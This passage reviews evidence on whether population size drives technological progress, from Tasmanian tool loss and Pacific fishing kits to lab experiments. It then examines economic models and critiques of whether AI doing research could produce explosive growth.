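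Tasmanians had also lost some technology. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones vanished from sites across the island around the same time, although Henrich acknowledges a suggestion that these bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals and that Tasmanians never fished.

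Henrich explains the losses with a model of imperfect copying. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most do worse, but a few improve on the original by luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of people who can learn from each other. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose copy is better than the original. A group needs about 600 people to maintain a skill for which α is seven times β, and about 1,700 to maintain one for which α is eight times β. A population of 1,000 would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second. Kremer gives Tasmania's population as between 1,200 and 5,000.

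Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept the harder skills of making woven baskets, seaworthy canoes and waterproof shelters. If copying errors had destroyed the simpler skill, the harder ones should have been lost first. They also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that the effect of group size disappears if people learn only from their parents.

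Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), answer the second objection well. If people copy their parents most of the time and the best performer occasionally, skills change more slowly, but the group size needed to maintain them stays the same. There is evidence that people learn this way. Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men also learn hunting from great elephant hunters. Henrich and colleagues left their answer on Tasmania for a separate paper, and the point about bone tools is a serious problem for the claim that isolation destroyed complex skills.

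Whether Tasmanians lost boomerangs and spear-throwers or never had them matters less for Kremer, whose model is about invention. His model fits equally well if people on the mainland invented these tools after the separation and Tasmanians never did, though this is still a comparison of only two places.

### Tool kits and group size

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in larger samples. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups at about the time of European contact. They counted the tools and the working parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited crab trap as sixteen. Island groups with more people had more tools and more complicated ones.

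*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) found a similar relationship among 40 small-scale societies that produced their own food. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of tool parts, and the risk of food shortages did not explain the pattern. The relationship mostly disappears among hunter-gatherers. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues conclude in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (2016) that the environment explains hunter-gatherers' tools better than population does.

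Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population against at least one other explanation, and only two supported population as the explanation. Henrich and colleagues dispute the count. They say it includes overlapping data three times and one paper without a test, and leaves out eight relevant studies, including some on languages and cities. They also argue that the negative studies measured the wrong population. A census counts the members of one group, but if neighbouring groups exchange ideas, the relevant population is all of them together.

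This argument is reasonable, and Kremer makes the same distinction when he refuses to compare Belgium with Zaire. But defenders of the theory could also use it to explain away almost any failed prediction. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), Dwight Read points to Inuit groups of a few hundred people who made very complex tools. Whether they count against the theory depends on how much those groups learned from each other, which nobody has measured. The Pacific islands are a better test because the ocean limited contact.

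Even there, better tools could have caused the larger populations. Better fishing equipment feeds more people, and Ashraf and Galor's results suggest that technology did raise population in this way. Large populations would then have better tools even if they invented no faster. Kremer's comparison of regions largely avoids this problem because the sea fixed each region's land area before the inventions.

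Experiments avoid it too, because the researcher chooses the group size. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues in which 366 male students, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, tried to improve virtual arrowheads and fishing nets over 15 rounds. The team reported that larger groups did better and that small groups were more likely to lose the ability to make the more complex tool. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse.

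*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances improved over successive generations of participants only when people learned from one predecessor, possibly because they struggled to remember several planes. Other experiments have supported a benefit from larger groups, so the laboratory evidence is mixed, and it covers only groups far smaller than any real society.

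### From tools to world growth

Kremer's hyperbola requires population to have a strong positive effect on technology, not just a positive one. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), summarising research on cultural evolution, reports that cultural complexity tends to rise with the logarithm of population. Henrich's equation also contains a logarithm, so doubling the population from 1,000 to 2,000 speeds up learning as much as doubling it from 1 million to 2 million. In Kremer's simple model, the second doubling adds a thousand times as much to the growth rate as the first.

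If the growth rate of technology depended on the logarithm of population, and population followed technology as Malthus thought, growth would not reach infinity in a finite time. It would still speed up forever once population was large enough for skills to improve. Tool counts are too crude a measure of technology to show which relationship is right.

The 2025 paper also cites theoretical work in which the connections between people matter more than their number. According to *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023), one reason is that groups in contact can combine each other's tools. If so, some of the acceleration in world population may have come from trade, writing and ocean travel, which connected more people as the population grew.

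## Growth models in which AI does the research

In Kremer's model, people do the inventing, so growth stopped accelerating once richer people had fewer children. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that AI could restart the acceleration by doing the research that a larger population would have done.

According to Davidson, the old feedback between ideas and population ended around 1880, and growth in the richest economies has since stayed at about 2% a year per person. If AI systems could do whatever human workers and researchers do, an economy could build more of them by investing part of its output, just as it builds factories, and the extra systems would produce more ideas.

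Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital has always been accumulable, and labour was too until the demographic transition. An economy that doubles its workers and factories can double its output with the same designs, because designs are nonrival. If it also improves the designs, output more than doubles. So growth speeds up when every important input is accumulable, unless the difficulty of finding new ideas rises too quickly.

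Besides ancient history, Davidson relies on models that economists built to explain steady growth in the twentieth century. These models also predict accelerating growth if machines can replace workers well enough. For example, suppose that technology improves by 1.5% a year for reasons outside the model, machines do all the work, and land doesn't matter. The stock of machines then grows at a rate proportional to technology, so its growth rate doubles every 47 years, even though AI does no research. For readers who distrust all such models, Davidson adds an argument from ignorance. Growth has sped up greatly before, nobody knows exactly why, and 120 steady years are too few to rule out another increase.

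Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product (GWP) growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current pace, and puts the chance of it this century at more than 10%. This estimate combines a more than 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time with a more than one-third chance that explosive growth follows. The 30% figure is outdated, as it rests partly on a 2017 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of full automation by 2080 at about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was worded. The one-third figure is a judgement about economics and is less outdated.

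Economists have been far more sceptical. In the survey of growth forecasts that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI, so it is weak evidence of what they think of this argument.

### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Standard growth models let capital respond to output but treat the growth of labour, and often of technology, as given. When Roodman makes every input respond to output, steady positive growth "essentially never occurs", because it requires the scale exponent B to be exactly 0. Even at B = 0.1, the growth rate would double with every thousandfold increase in output.

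Pietro Peretto proposed a way around this in 2020. In his model, new firms enter at exactly the rate needed to spread research spending thinly enough to keep growth steady. Davidson objects that the model also implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that banning new firms would send output to infinity.

Charles Jones's explanation, that steady population growth kept income growth steady, is more plausible. Davidson puts about 75% probability on some version of it. Because this explanation predicts slower growth as population growth falls, Roodman's result doesn't by itself favour acceleration. The explanation also implies that the steady growth of the past century is weak evidence about a world in which AI does the research.

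### A worked case

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Davidson. AI replaces all human labour, so output depends on technology A, machines K and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × K^(1 − γ)

The economy invests a constant share i of its output in new machines, and nothing wears out:

growth rate of K = i × A / K^γ

Research effort is proportional to the number of machines, so the idea production function becomes

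growth rate of A = g × K^λ / A^β

The growth of machines speeds up if technology grows more than γ times as fast as machines do. The growth of technology speeds up if technology grows less than λ/β times as fast as machines do. Both can happen at once only if γ is smaller than λ/β, which means

λ > γ × β

This is Kremer's condition with machines in place of people. When it holds, the economy ends up between the two limits, because technology's growth rate settles at (λ + γ)/(1 + β) times the growth rate of machines.

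*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With these values, growth accelerates if the land share is below about 0.31. Roodman's value of 0.1 is well below that, but the acceleration is still much weaker than in Kremer's simple model, as the table shows for the same λ and β.

| Land share | Change in growth rate when people double (Kremer's simple model) | Change in growth rate when machines double |
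|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +42% | +11% |
| 0.2 | +21% | +6% |
| 1/3 | −3% | −1% |

In Kremer's simple model, population grows as soon as technology allows, but machines have to be built from output, so their number can grow faster only if each machine produces more. That requires extra technology, which uses up more of the easy ideas. At a land share of 0.1, the growth rate rises tenfold only after the number of machines has doubled about 22 times, to more than four million times its starting level.

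An economy can therefore meet the condition and still take a very long time to reach Davidson's 30%. To get there soon, it needs a large jump at the start, and the cost of machines limits that jump. An economy that invests 30% of its output can add 30% to its machines in a year only if its existing machines are worth no more than one year's output. How quickly a robot or a data centre pays for itself may matter as much as λ and β for reaching Davidson's threshold.

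### AI that improves only its own software

AI companies could close a smaller loop sooner, without robots or new factories. Suppose they have a fixed number of chips, C, and use AI only to make AI software more efficient. If A is now the efficiency of the software, the chips can run C × A artificial researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the idea production function then gives

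growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. This is a much stricter condition than λ > γ × β because a 1% improvement in software provides only 1% more researchers, while in the worked case with a land share of 0.1, each 1% improvement in technology comes with about 4% more machines to do research. With the economy-wide values of λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, λ is far below β and growth would not accelerate, but AI software has its own λ and β.

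*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates whether this loop could sustain itself. Tadepalli argues that AI has to learn to do a growing share of research tasks as well as become cheaper to run. Otherwise, the tasks it can't do hold research back, or the same chips have to cover more tasks as it learns them. Tadepalli objects to the simple equation's assumption that enough copies of a weak system are as good as a strong one, because it would also make some number of first-year computer science students better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

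Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed 1. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. This result mostly reflects poor data, since published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out the chips that companies need for training and experiments, and a chip shortage could stop the loop.

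A software loop that is too weak to sustain itself could still contribute to a wider one. Suppose AI also designs better chips, so that the same money runs more artificial researchers. In the simple equation, growth then accelerates if

λ/β for software + λ/β for chips > 1

Two fields with a ratio of 0.6 each would not produce explosive growth separately, but they would in combination. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study this effect across the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), where progress in one sector can speed up research in others. Requiring software to grow explosively by itself is therefore too strict a test of whether the whole economy can.

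### Tasks that stay with people

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones considers 30% growth "very unlikely", partly on historical grounds. Davidson argues that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and could do so again. Jones replies that early growth was so close to zero that the ratio could be almost anything, and that history shows a rise of only about three percentage points. Davidson accepts that this weakens the argument, but answers that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth. That is a good reply to anyone who rules out 30% growth, but it gives no reason to expect growth that fast.

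Jones's main objection is that bottlenecks would limit growth. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent, because food became cheap. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30% a year without speeding up economic growth. People spend a growing share of their income on whatever hasn't improved, such as crossing town or mending a broken limb. Driverless cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

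Jones calculates that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson gets a fourfold increase, using what he considers a standard elasticity of substitution between tasks, two thirds. (The elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.) Davidson's figure appears to leave workers where they are. If they move to the tasks that still need them, the most that output can rise is

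(share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Tadepalli uses this formula for research, but it applies equally to an economy in which people originally do every task.

| Elasticity σ | Half of tasks left to people | A tenth left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 2/3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |

An eightfold increase would allow about eight years of growth at 30% a year, and a thousandfold increase about 26 years. Such bottlenecks prevent explosive growth from continuing forever, but they allow a burst of it if automation is fast and machines become plentiful. Jones agrees that a decade of 30% growth is more plausible than a sustained period.

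Jones also expects pilots, doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist their own replacement. Davidson answers that if one region allowed automation, it would grow so fast that others would copy it or become a tiny part of the world economy. Resistance is therefore unlikely to prevent automation permanently, but it could still delay it for a long time.

Bottlenecks also affect research itself. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Jones shows that a 1% improvement in machines speeds up research by 1% times machines' share of research spending. If that share is a fifth, research speeds up by 0.2%. The share falls as machines get better at the same tasks, so further improvements help less and less unless AI also takes over new tasks. Some of the remaining tasks may be slow no matter who does them, such as building a bigger particle collider to test a theory.

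Davidson accepts that a few essential tasks could prevent explosive growth, but thinks AI might eventually do them all, or people might reorganise work to avoid them. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck keeps growth below 30%, but admits he had spent very little time on the question.

### Too many researchers at once

Even if AI can do every research task, a million AI researchers may not be able to work usefully on the same problem. The models above assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this assumption implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and start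 again.

Trammell therefore limits useful research effort to what the available tools can coordinate, and assumes that better tools raise the limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of artificial researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology, growth explodes later than the usual models predict. If it rises more slowly still, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever.

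AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share results immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the limit greatly, but only once, and not to remove it. Identical copies also tend to share blind spots. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, so Trammell proposes giving the same problem to increasingly large teams of AI agents and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

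*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an idea it credits to Trammell to estimate how much growth could still accelerate despite limits to parallel work. It replaces the usual power law with a logarithm, so each tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. The paper conservatively estimates that research effort will increase ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Even with the logarithm, this would raise the growth of technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. However, the calculation assumes that ideas don't get harder to find, so 19.6% is too high. Limits to parallel work are a strong objection to the idea that growth will accelerate forever, but they count less against a large, temporary increase.

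### How long each round takes

Ord raises a related problem. Each AI system needs time to design and train its successor, which Ord calls the generation time. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, the first takes two years to produce, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years.

If no generation can take less than three months, AI becomes 16 times as capable in the first three years and nine months, then improves 16-fold every year. This growth is extremely fast, but it is exponential and never reaches infinity. Ord proves that when improvement comes in steps, capability can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Kremer's simple model reached infinity for a similar reason, because it put no limit on how fast people could multiply.

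Growth can also accelerate forever without such a date, as in Lee's equations. Ord regards this as the normal case once he accounts for generation times. He expects growth to speed up while generation times fall, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off.

This is a good reason to ignore the dates when the models predict infinite growth, but not to expect slow change. If AI made AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, companies would still make a decade of progress, at the earlier pace, every year.

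### How much research AI can do now

AI already does part of this work, and AI companies report that it speeds up their research. But Tadepalli points out that each company publishes different statistics, and it isn't clear that these are the ones that matter most for forecasting an explosion. Tadepalli instead estimates capability from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On software and research tasks, this length has doubled every four to seven months for the best models.

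The trend suggests that the share of research that AI can do is growing quickly, but Ord warns against reading too much into this measure. The tests cover routine computer work, with tasks of up to 16 hours, and a model could do all of it perfectly but still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. If some research tasks need those abilities and people still have to do them, Benjamin Jones's argument applies, and research will speed up much less than the test results suggest.
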